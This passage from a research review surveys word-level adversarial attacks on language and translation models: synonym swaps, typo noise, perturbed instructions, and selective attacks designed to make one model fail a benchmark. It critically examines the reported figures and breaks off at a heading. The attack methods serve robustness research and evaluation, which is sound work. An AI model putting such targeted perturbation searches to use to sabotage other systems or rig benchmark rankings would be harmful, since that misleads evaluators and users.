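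The attack can require about 5,000 translations per sentence, which is practical on the attacker's own computer but expensive and conspicuous on a commercial service. Computing the score also requires a reference translation, which a researcher has but a real attacker usually would not.

Ni and colleagues report these results for English–Chinese translation, and the relative drop is calculated from their figures. T1 and T2 are two sets of 9,000 sentence pairs.

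| Victim | Data | Clean BLEU | Points lost | Relative drop | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | T1 | 36.8 | 20 | 54% | 14% |
| mBART | T1 | 31.4 | 17 | 54% | 15% |
| T5 | T2 | 31.1 | 16 | 51% | 14% |
| mBART | T2 | 27.1 | 17 | 63% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | T2 | not reported | 15.8 | unknown | 15.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B | T2 | not reported | 14.9 | unknown | 16.2% |

T5 and mBART are translation systems here, not instruction-following models. The mBART rows may be mislabeled, because Ni and colleagues' links for mBART lead to OPUS-MT models, an older and smaller family.

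The two language models lost slightly fewer points than the translation systems, but this does not show that they are more robust, because the relative loss depends on the starting score. Llama's loss of 15.8 BLEU points would be 53% if it started at 30, much like the others, but 79% if it started at 20. Ni and colleagues also do not give the prompt or say whether they used the instruction-tuned or untuned versions of Llama and Gemma.

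Earlier attacks lowered the same two models' scores less. Seq2Sick, from 2020, lowered Llama's score by 11.2 points, and Morpheus, which changes the grammatical forms of words, lowered it by 13.6. Both also changed more of the text. The attacks ranked the same on Gemma, so the new search seems stronger than these two, regardless of the clean scores.

The attack may lower the score without finding a translation mistake. One test sentence begins "General Edward Hand, the local military commander", and the attack on mBART replaced "General" with "Admiral", which lowered the BLEU score by 19 points. A correct translation of the changed sentence would call him an admiral and lose points for it. The other attacks that Ni and colleagues show on this sentence have similar problems. One changed "treason" to "corruption", and another added "William" to Hand's name.

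The average sentence in these data has 16.5 words, so changing 15.6% of the words means replacing two or three. In the invented 20-word example, three faithful replacements lower a perfect BLEU score by 46%. Real translations start with much lower scores and the calculation does not apply to them exactly, but correct translations of altered words could account for a large part of the drops in the table. Ni and colleagues report no human judgments that would show whether they do.

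Ni and colleagues also tested the attack on news classification, with access only to the models' labels. It succeeded on 37.8% of texts with Llama and 36.5% with Gemma, close to the 36.9% for a small BERT variant trained on news topics. These success rates are easier to interpret than the translation results, although news topics overlap and some changed labels may be reasonable.

There is therefore very little direct evidence on word-level attacks that search against an instruction-tuned translator. It appears to come mainly from two small models in one language pair, and even these may not have been instruction-tuned.

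### Making sentences harder to translate

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) provides results for newer and larger models, but its method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), changes what the source means. Kalikman and colleagues wanted harder tests because the best systems now get nearly identical scores on standard ones. ATO searches for source texts that a model predicts will be translated poorly. The model bases its prediction on the source alone, and ATO never runs the translation systems during the search.

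At each step, ATO uses gradients to estimate which replacements would most lower the predicted quality. It keeps 50 versions of the text and tries 64 changes to each. It then retains mostly the best of these 3,200 candidates, plus a few chosen at random so that the search does not get stuck. One variant, ATO-Direct, swaps only whole words, usually one to three. The other, ATO-TwoPhase, can also change parts of words, which produces gibberish, and then runs a second search for more fluent wording.

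The second variant can change most of a sentence, as when it turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The result is not an adversarial example in the sense used so far, because the correct translation is completely different. Kalikman and colleagues therefore discard the original reference translation and use xCOMET, a trained model that rates a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with its source.

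They translated 200 short English texts into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. The table gives xCOMET scores averaged over the five languages. NLLB is an older translation system, and the others are language models or built on them.

| Translator | Original | ATO-Direct | ATO-TwoPhase | Two random common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| TranslateGemma-27b | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
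| Tower-Plus-72B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Both variants lower the scores of every model, including those from 2026, but putting two random common words into the text lowers them further for every model and every language. On MetricX, a second automatic measure that runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), Gemini averaged 1.9 on the original texts and 4.4 on both the ATO-TwoPhase texts and the randomly altered ones.

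Random words make a sentence senseless, and a senseless sentence may have no good translation. An automatic measure may also give a low score to a faithful translation of nonsense. The same problem affects ATO to a lesser degree. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the grammar of the original texts at 4.0, compared with 2.9 for ATO-Direct and 2.4 for ATO-TwoPhase. The main advantage of the search over random words is that it produces more natural texts, not harder ones.

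Human ratings fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 and 3.4, each with a margin of error of about 0.3. They cover only NLLB's translations of 25 source texts, so for the newer models the evidence of worse translations comes entirely from automatic measures.

NLLB sometimes made errors when a word did not fit its context. When translating "it was my cable to assist you today" into Czech, it wrote about a telegram. In another text it left out the word "joist", which made no sense there. The clearest error was in a Spanish translation of a story about a fight. NLLB had translated the unaltered version correctly, but when the opening sentence was changed, it left out the whole sentence, and a reader of the Spanish could not tell that anything was missing.

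### Typing errors and other random noise

The evidence is better for typing errors than for word substitutions. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) tested whether translation models still had the brittleness that researchers found in 2017. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words in a standard test set by swapping two neighbouring characters, dropping a character, doubling one, or replacing one with the character on an adjacent key.

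They measured quality with COMET, another trained metric, and fitted a straight line to the loss in quality against the share of corrupted words. The slope gives the number of points a model would lose if every word contained an error, so a slope of −20 means a loss of about ten points when half the words are corrupted. The table shows the losses for English–German.

| Model | Clean COMET | Swapped | Dropped | Doubled | Adjacent key |
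|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (74 million parameters) | 84.6 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 74.1 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 87.8 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 3.7 | 26.2 |
| TowerInstruct (7 billion) | 88.2 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (size undisclosed) | 88.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

On clean text, OPUS scores only about four points below GPT-3.5. With a swap in every word, OPUS's translations are almost worthless, while GPT-3.5 loses about four points. TowerInstruct and GPT-3.5 are instruction-tuned, whereas OPUS and NLLB are trained only to translate. NLLB does about as well as TowerInstruct, so instruction tuning cannot fully explain the difference in robustness.

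Size and training on many languages don't explain the difference in robustness either. On English–French, swaps lowered the score of an older multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters almost as much as they lowered OPUS's, while a version of NLLB of nearly the same size was about as robust as the larger one. GPT-3.5 was also vulnerable to swaps on Korean–English, where they lowered its score by 20.9 points.

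The order is the same on real messages, but the gaps are smaller. Peters and Martins had each model translate social media posts in two versions, the raw text and one that people had cleaned up by hand. In the English posts, 6.9% of the words were noisy. For English–German, the estimated quality was lower on the raw posts than on the cleaned ones by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for TowerInstruct and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

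These results do not carry over to synonym attacks. A misspelled word still has its intended meaning, so the model should recover that word, and Peters and Martins could fairly grade every translation against the clean source and the original reference. But if an attack replaces "General" with "Admiral", the model should translate "Admiral", even if the writer once meant "General". A trained spelling corrector restored more than 40 COMET points to OPUS on heavily corrupted English–French text, but it would not help against synonyms, which are spelled correctly.

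The noise was also random, so GPT-3.5's results are good evidence that it copes with careless typing, but weak evidence of how it would handle changes chosen by an adversarial search, even if they were all typing errors.

### Noise in the example translations

A translation prompt often includes a few example sentences with their translations. Errors in these examples can make the model's output worse even when the sentence to be translated is clean. Chitale, Gala and Dabre (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation*, using versions of Llama 2 and BLOOM, two open model families, with about 7 billion parameters each. Some were only pretrained, and others were also fine-tuned to follow instructions or to translate.

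The models received one, four or eight samples, with 10% to 75% of the text on one side altered. Some changes affected whole words, for example by repeating or reordering them. Others deleted or replaced short runs of characters, changed punctuation, or split and joined words as faulty scanning software does. None of the changes were chosen by searching for the most harmful ones.

Noise in the samples generally made the translations worse, even though the instruction remained clear. Errors in the sample translations usually did more harm than errors in the sample sources, probably because the model imitates the sample translations when it writes its own. BLOOMZ and ALMA, the further-trained versions of BLOOM and Llama 2, were also sensitive to errors in the sources. Noise sometimes improved the results, particularly with the base Llama 2 model.

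The position of a noisy sample also mattered. Chitale and colleagues advise placing clean samples nearest to the sentence to be translated. This suggests that an attacker with access to the samples would do best to alter the last one. Usually the developer writes the samples and the attacker controls only the text to be translated, so noisy samples are more often a quality problem than a security problem.

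## Word changes in the instruction

A prompt for classification or translation usually combines an instruction, such as "Label this review positive or negative", with the text to be labelled or translated. The attacks described so far change the text. Some researchers change the instruction instead. Papers often use "robustness" for both, although the results mean different things.

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents the prompt as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the text. An attacker who changes the text looks for a separate change to each x, while one who changes the instruction looks for a single change to P that makes the model fail on as many texts as possible.

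Suppose a developer uses the instruction "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" for 1,000 film reviews, one of which reads "The sentiment is honest and the jokes land." In an example from *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025), TextFooler replaces "sentiment" with "emotion" in an instruction like this one. That change could affect the labels of all 1,000 reviews. The same replacement in the quoted review could make the model wrongly label it negative, but the other 999 labels would stay the same.

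Replacing a word in the instruction can change all 1,000 answers. A single changed label means little, because a few borderline reviews may switch in each direction and leave accuracy at 90%. A fall to 70% would show that the model has misunderstood the task or the required answer format. For example, it might reply "joy" because the instruction now asks about emotion.

The person who writes the instruction is usually not an adversary. In a spam filter or a translation service, the developer writes the instruction and outsiders supply only the text. An outsider who could edit the instruction could add "always answer positive", which would work better than replacing words with synonyms. Zhu and colleagues therefore present their altered instructions as imitations of ordinary users' mistakes and word choices.

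Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that many real requests do not divide neatly into an instruction and a text. For example, the question "How do I politely turn down a wedding invitation in French?" is both. The distinction works best for an application that uses one instruction for many texts.

### PromptRobust and its performance drop rate

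Zhu and colleagues first released their benchmark in 2023 under the name PromptBench. It covers 13 datasets, including sentiment analysis, inference between sentences, translation and mathematics. They adapted seven attacks, which add typing errors, replace words (TextFooler and BERT-Attack), append irrelevant text or reword the whole instruction.

They measure the damage with the performance drop rate, or PDR:

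PDR = 1 − (score with the altered instruction / score with the original instruction).

The score is accuracy for classification and BLEU for translation. For classification, the PDR has the same formula as the attack success rate, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives a PDR of 0.20. An altered instruction can also turn wrong answers right, and the PDR is negative if the altered instruction scores higher than the original.

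The search takes many model calls because the attacker has to run each candidate instruction on the whole set of texts. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a dataset to produce one altered instruction, which would be 100,000 calls for 1,000 texts. The table shows the average PDR for the two word-level attacks on some of the datasets.

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
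| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Translation of talks (IWSLT 2017) | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Translation of United Nations documents | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Word replacement lowered performance more on average than any other kind of change. Zhu and colleagues give the average loss as 39% in their introduction and 33% in their results. The loss varied widely between instructions. On SST-2, its standard deviation is larger than its average, so some altered instructions did almost no harm while others severely reduced performance.

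Translation appears more robust than classification mostly because the translation tests exclude Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models. Zhu and colleagues left them out because these models produced meaningless translations. For the other four models, the average PDR over all seven attacks is about 0.10 on the two translation datasets and 0.11 on the eight classification datasets.

These translation losses are easier to interpret than those from attacks on the source text. The source is unchanged, so the original reference is still a fair standard if the altered instruction asks for the same translation. However, each test used only about 100 sentences. The attacker tried many instructions on those same sentences and kept the one that produced the worst translations, so some of the loss may be due to chance.

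### Why some models lost so much

The losses differ far more between models than between tasks:

| Model | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Clean accuracy, QNLI | PDR, TextFooler | PDR, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 95.9% | 93.7% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Flan-T5-large | 94.8% | 85.1% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 96.1% | 64.5% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 92.9% | 77.5% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 90.3% | 14.9% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
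| Vicuna-13B | 21.1% | 27.8% | 0.80 | 0.84 |

(The PDRs are averages over all the datasets on which each model was tested. GPT-4's clean accuracies come from a separate test.)

SST-2 and QNLI each have two possible labels, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Vicuna's 21.1% and Llama 2's 14.9% suggest that these models often gave no recognizable label even when the instruction was intact. Zhu and colleagues also found replies such as "None of the above choices" after an attack. Much of the accuracy loss for these two models may come from answers in the wrong form, which a developer would notice at once.

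GPT-4's figures may greatly understate how much performance it would lose to a direct attack. A search against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues reused the instructions they had found by attacking ChatGPT. Instructions found this way usually transferred poorly to other models. For example, those that BERT-Attack found for ChatGPT gave a PDR of only 0.05 on Flan-T5-large, compared with 0.21 for a search against Flan-T5-large itself.

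In a separate test on GPT-4, Zhu and colleagues combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE, an existing collection of altered texts. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 96.1% with ordinary instructions and texts and 63.5% with altered texts alone. It fell to 2.0% when TextFooler had also changed the instruction, and to zero when BERT-Attack had. A model that could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones would still get about half of them right, so these results again suggest that GPT-4 gave answers in the wrong form or reversed the labels.

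Examples in the prompt made the models more resistant. With three labelled examples after the instruction, the average PDR over all attacks was 0.21, compared with 0.33 or 0.34 without them. This may be because the examples show the model which task to do and how to answer, so it depends less on the instruction's wording.

Some word changes also change the task. In one mathematics prompt, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address", and BERT-Attack changed it to "calculate the sum". A model that follows the second instruction will get a subtraction problem wrong. Five volunteers judged that at least 85% of a sample of altered instructions kept their meaning, and excluding the unacceptable ones lowered the average PDR only from 0.31 to 0.29 for TextFooler and from 0.33 to 0.31 for BERT-Attack. However, the volunteers were lenient, and even accepted an instruction to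 resolve a "mathematical answer" instead of a "mathematical question".

A larger objection is that ordinary users do not search for the most harmful wording. The PDR is therefore a poor estimate of how much a careless choice of words usually lowers performance, even if every altered instruction is one that somebody might write.

### Phrases that should make no difference

In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added a phrase that should change nothing, rather than searching for harmful wordings. One example is "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "unrelated" with nine near synonyms and "text" with eight nouns that are common in FLAN, the collection of instructions used to train the models they tested.

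The largest model, Flan-UL2, answered 53.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the instruction had no added phrase. Changing the noun lowered this to 33.3% on average. The drop depended heavily on the noun, averaging 1.2 points for "answers" and 35.1 points for "questions" across all the synonyms of "unrelated".

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate such words with particular tasks during instruction tuning. That would explain why a word like "questions" can mislead it even in a phrase that adds no new instruction. But they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. An answer that gave the right option with a few extra words would count as wrong, so the phrases may have affected the form of the answers more than the choice of option.

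### Repairing the instruction

Agrawal and colleagues tested several remedies on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Flan-T5-large, using three classification tasks with six instructions each. They altered the instructions with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. The attacks could not change the label names.

In self-denoising, the model is given the damaged instruction and a few example repairs, and must restore the original wording. One example turns "the made coupling of condemns" back into "the given pair of sentences". TextFooler had evidently replaced "sentences" with a synonym for the verb's legal meaning. The model can repeat the repair up to five times, stopping when the wording no longer changes. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on 2,882 pairs of damaged and original texts.

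Of the other remedies, ensembling has the model write five versions of the instruction, then takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. Representation alignment trains the model to give damaged and original instructions similar internal vectors. Perplexity smoothing replaces important words to lower the instruction's perplexity.

| Remedy | PDR, TextFooler | PDR, typing errors | Accuracy, original instruction |
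|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | 79.3% |
| Ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 80.0% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 79.8% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 0.125 | 0.015 | 80.0% |
| Repeated self-denoising, fine-tuned | 0.072 | 0.030 | 79.1% |

In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, repeated self-denoising without fine-tuning removed about 80% of the loss from typing errors but only 28% of the loss from word replacements, which are harder to undo. Fine-tuning removed about 60% of each. The training pairs included texts altered by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, the same attacks used in the tests, so fine-tuning may help less against other kinds of alterations.

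On these averages, the version with fine-tuning raises accuracy by about five points when the instruction is damaged but lowers it by one point when the instruction is intact, so it helps overall only if more than about one instruction in six is damaged. The version without fine-tuning raises accuracy by about four points on damaged instructions and lowers it by only 0.1 on intact ones. Either version can need little compute, because an application that uses one instruction for thousands of texts needs to repair it only once. A developer with some labelled texts could also test a few wordings on them and keep the best.

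### Training on damaged instructions

Developers can instead include damaged instructions in the training data. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, shuffled, cut, inserted and replaced words, among other changes. In one example, "give the correct answer" became "give the forty answer". During training, they also shifted the numerical representations of the words slightly in the direction that increased the model's error. The training loss is

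L = L(noisy prompt) + λ · L(noisy prompt + shift),

where λ sets how much weight the shifted version receives. The starting shift is smaller when the instructions are already badly distorted, so that the two kinds of noise together do not overwhelm the model.

With the better of two distortion measures, Llama-3-8B's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 97.4 to 98.2 on SST-2 and from 95.0 to 95.9 on AG News. These gains show that noisy training can make a slightly better classifier. Bai and colleagues describe them as evidence of greater robustness, but the scores don't measure how much performance drops after an attack on the instruction. A model fine-tuned for one task may also need the instruction very little, since it has seen the task thousands of times.

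Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on about 123,000 general instructions, damaging anywhere from none to all of them. They then tested the model on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with all the test instructions damaged. It scored 50.6% after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8% when half of the training instructions were damaged. But it had scored 54.9% before tuning, so the damaged training data only prevented a loss that clean tuning had caused. On MMLU, training on damaged instructions made almost no difference.

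### Whether newer models still lose as much

Comparing Agrawal and colleagues' results with those in PromptRobust gives little reason to think that Llama 3 resists altered instructions better than Llama 2. Averaged over TextFooler and DeepWordBug, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024, had a PDR of 0.19 in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, while Llama-2-13b-chat, from 2023, had 0.55 in Zhu and colleagues' earlier tests for PromptRobust. But both groups also tested Flan-T5-large, and its PDR fell by roughly the same factor, from 0.17 to 0.06, although the model was the same, so the later tests were evidently milder.

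The closest evidence on 2025 models comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests without searching for the most harmful wording. The changes could affect the questions as well as the instructions. The table shows the average loss in percentage points from the worst change of each kind.

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and similar changes | Paraphrase |
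|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Paraphrasing is closer to synonym replacement than typing errors are, and three of these four models lost less than a point from it. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. *LANTERN* (2026) reports an average loss of only 2.85% after changes to the prompts of IFEval, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to hurt recent models much less than one would expect from PromptRobust's figures, but neither study repeats PromptRobust's search for the worst instruction. Such a search against a 2026 model could still find wordings that seriously reduce its performance.

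For translation, *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) examined instructions containing the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make. Spelling-type errors made the translations worse, but phrasing errors did not. Switching between correctly written instructions affected quality more than the errors did.

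## Differences between model families and the effect of instruction tuning

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma are families of open models from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google. If an attack succeeds more often on a Llama model than on a Qwen model, many differences between them could be the cause. The companies train on different text, and one model's training data may include the test items. The models also use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens, so a rare synonym may be a single familiar token for one model and three tokens for another. The models have had different instruction tuning, and one is usually more accurate before the attack.

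The ranking of two models can also depend on the measure and the task. A model that loses more accuracy under attack may still be more accurate afterwards than the other. The confidence elicitation attack of Formento and colleagues succeeded more often on Mistral than on Llama for news topics, but less often for true-or-false questions. Yang and colleagues found T5 easier to fool than OPT or Llama on some classification tasks, but T5 differs from them in architecture and training data. When Agrawal and colleagues altered the instructions, the relative drop in accuracy was about three times as large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as for the much smaller Flan-T5-large, possibly because Google had tuned Flan-T5 on many classification tasks.

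### Attacks that single out one model

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for word changes that would hurt one model and spare its competitors. They used 285 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and three open models of similar size: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. If y is the correct option for a question Q, an altered question Q′ singles out the target model M when

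M(Q) = y and M(Q′) ≠ y,

while both of the other models answer y to Q and to Q′.

The attacker could read each model's probabilities for the letters A to D, and could change the question or the instruction but not the answer options. After trying 17 existing attacks, Dubrovsky and colleagues chose two that seemed most likely to make one model fail but not the others. BAE replaces words with suggestions from BERT, and DeepWordBug introduces typing errors. They first ran each attack in its usual form, which searches against the target model alone. They then added a rule that rejects any change that makes another model fail. The table shows the percentage points lost under the usual form.

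| Target | Clean accuracy | Target's loss, BAE | Other two models' losses, BAE | Target's loss, typing errors | Other two models' losses, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 22 | 8 and 9 | 15 | 4 and 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 16 | 6 and 5 | 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 12 | 6 and 5 | 12 | 2 and 4 |

According to the paper, the gap between the target and the other models is rarely more than five points without the added rule, but in these figures it is always at least six. An ordinary attack is therefore already selective, because it fits its changes to the model it searches against. This effect can change how the models rank. Qwen came first on the original questions, but after the BAE attack aimed at it, Qwen scored 52%, behind Llama's 60% and barely ahead of Mistral's 51%.

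BAE reversed about 30% of Qwen's correct answers, compared with 23% for Llama and 20% for Mistral. With so few questions, the difference between Qwen and Llama could be due to chance. Typing errors reversed about 20% of the correct answers for both Qwen and Mistral, and 12% for Llama. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data, tokenizer or alignment may explain its sensitivity, but all of these differ between the models, so the experiment cannot show which matters.

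A second set of results in the paper shows Qwen2-7B losing only five points under the same BAE attack. These results are probably a copying error, because they are identical to Qwen's results in the run that targeted Llama.

The added rule worked best with Mistral as the target. BAE lowered Mistral's accuracy by 13 points, while Qwen's stayed the same and Llama's rose by two. With Qwen as the target, Qwen's loss grew from 22 points to 27, but Mistral still lost eight points, the same as without the rule, which should have prevented that loss. Llama's result in that run, like several others, covers only college chemistry questions. Most of the losses reported for these results subtract a chemistry score from the accuracy on all 285 questions, so they combine the effect of the attack with the difficulty of the subject.

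Dubrovsky and colleagues report no human check that the altered questions kept their answers. Such a check matters because readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues could identify the original label of only 55% of the reviews that BAE had altered. The added rule, which the usual form of the attack lacks, offers some protection, since a question that two other models still answer correctly has probably kept its answer.

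In a further experiment, a language model learned to paraphrase whole questions in ways that lowered a newer Qwen model's accuracy by ten points, to 71%. Paraphrases written to help the Qwen model raised its accuracy by five points, to 86%, while Llama lost 16 points. The Qwen model is identified as Qwen2.5-7B in the main text but as Qwen3-8B-Instruct in the appendix. The paper does not specify whether the three models in the word-level tests were instruction-tuned.

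### Word-level noise in open and commercial models

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in October, covers newer models but does not search for harmful changes. Most of the changes they call word-level are typing errors, extra spaces, and joined or split words. Only one, deleting function words such as "the" and "of", affects whole words. Their closest test to synonym replacement is a lexical paraphrase, which restates each question in different vocabulary.

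The table shows the average loss in percentage points on six multiple-choice tests, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Function words deleted | Typing errors | Lexical paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 8.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 5.1 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 5.9 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
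| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 6.2 | 9.3 | −2.7 (a gain) |

The changes seem fair. GPT-5, set to reason longer than in the main test, judged that 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. Human annotators agreed with its judgments on 94% of a smaller sample.

Claude lost the fewest points from deleted function words and typing errors, although extra spaces lowered its score by 6.5 points. This is weak evidence that Claude is more robust than the others. For the most harmful word-level change, the 95% confidence intervals for the loss overlap, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain why its clean accuracy was lower than that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

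Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, and each lost about six points of accuracy when function words were deleted. This was 8% of Qwen's original accuracy but 14% of Llama's, because Llama started much lower. Which model lost more points also depends on the tests included. Over all six tests, the most harmful word-level change lowered Llama's score by 9.4 points and Qwen's by 8.5, but over three of them it lowered Qwen's by 7.1 and Llama's by 5.0.

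A Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, tested only on those three, lost 2.8 points to word-level changes, the least of any model. It lost the most, 17.7 points, when quotation marks, spaces or blank lines surrounded the prompt. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so no family was consistently the most robust.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a "brittleness score" for each model. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, let D be the question and let P be its wording. The variance of Y has two parts:

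Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

Some of the variation in a model's correctness is between questions, because the model consistently gets some right and others wrong. The rest is within questions, because the model can answer the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is the within-question variation divided by the total. It is about a half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

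However, the score depends heavily on a model's accuracy. Two models might each waver on ten of 100 questions, answering them correctly in half of the wordings. If the first always gets 50 of the other questions right and 40 wrong, its score is 10%. If the second always gets the other 90 right, its score is 53%. The more accurate model appears five times as brittle, even though both waver on the same number of questions. The score can show whether a model's errors come mainly from hard questions or from wording, but it should not be used to rank families.

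Both this study and the selective-attack study use question benchmarks. Neither tests sentiment classification, topic classification or translation.

### Whether instruction tuning makes models less robust

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version avoids some of these problems, because the two usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training. Instruction tuning often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

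Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) that robustness tends to fall with tuning, and they repeated this conclusion in the 2025 journal version. They are not the group that developed TDOA.

They chose 1,000 open questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. They then altered 10%, 20% or 33% of each question at random, by replacing words with synonyms, swapping nearby words or misspelling words. A reward model from the Beaver project scored the answers. The measure of damage was

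drop rate = (score on original − score on altered) / score on original.

The table shows the drop rates averaged over the three amounts of change. Alpaca is Llama with supervised fine-tuning, and Beaver adds preference training.

| Model | Tuning | Clean score | Synonyms | Swaps | Misspellings | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 22.6 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 19.8% | 7.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | supervised | 37.2 | 2.8% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 7.8% |
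| Beaver-7B | supervised and preference | 43.2 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama2-7B | none | 50.2 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | supervised and preference | 60.8 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 12.1% | 5.4% |

Beaver lost more than Llama under all three kinds of change. In the Llama 2 family, the difference between the tuned and base models is small and comes mostly from misspellings. With synonyms, the tuned model lost slightly less. Wang and colleagues also used a separate model to score how harmful the answers were. Tuning made these scores much steadier for Llama 2, with an average change of 0.3% instead of 6.2%, but less steady for the older Llama family.

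The reward scores are a shaky basis for comparing models. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, with the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B given by

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is an answer's score. Adding 50 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged but would shrink the drop rates, and could change which model has the larger one. With a third of each question misspelled, Llama lost 6.9 points and Alpaca lost 9.5. As a percentage of the clean score, Llama's loss is larger, at 31% compared with 26%.

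The base Llama model's scores also had less room to fall, which can make it appear robust. Its average on unaltered questions was 22.6, close to the score of an irrelevant answer. When the words of "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" were thoroughly scrambled, Beaver defined "what" instead of "veronica" and still scored 21.5.

The reward model reads the altered question along with the answer, so strange wording may lower the score even if the answer is just as good. When "of" in the Veronica question became "that", which is not really a synonym, Beaver still answered that Veronica is a female name of Latin origin meaning "true image", but the score fell from 42.3 to 31.9. When a colon replaced "of", Beaver wrongly called the name a variant of Virginia, and the score rose slightly. *reWordBench* (2025) tested this weakness directly and found that leading reward models do substantially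 worse when their inputs change in ways that should not affect their judgments.

Wang and colleagues picked questions to which Beaver had given long answers, which may have made it look especially fragile. Any change to the wording could lead to a shorter answer, and the reward model seems to give longer answers higher scores. In one example, Beaver's score fell from 91.7 to 40.8 when its answer changed from a detailed list of five security tools to a short list of five reasonable measures.

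### The opposite result in LANTERN

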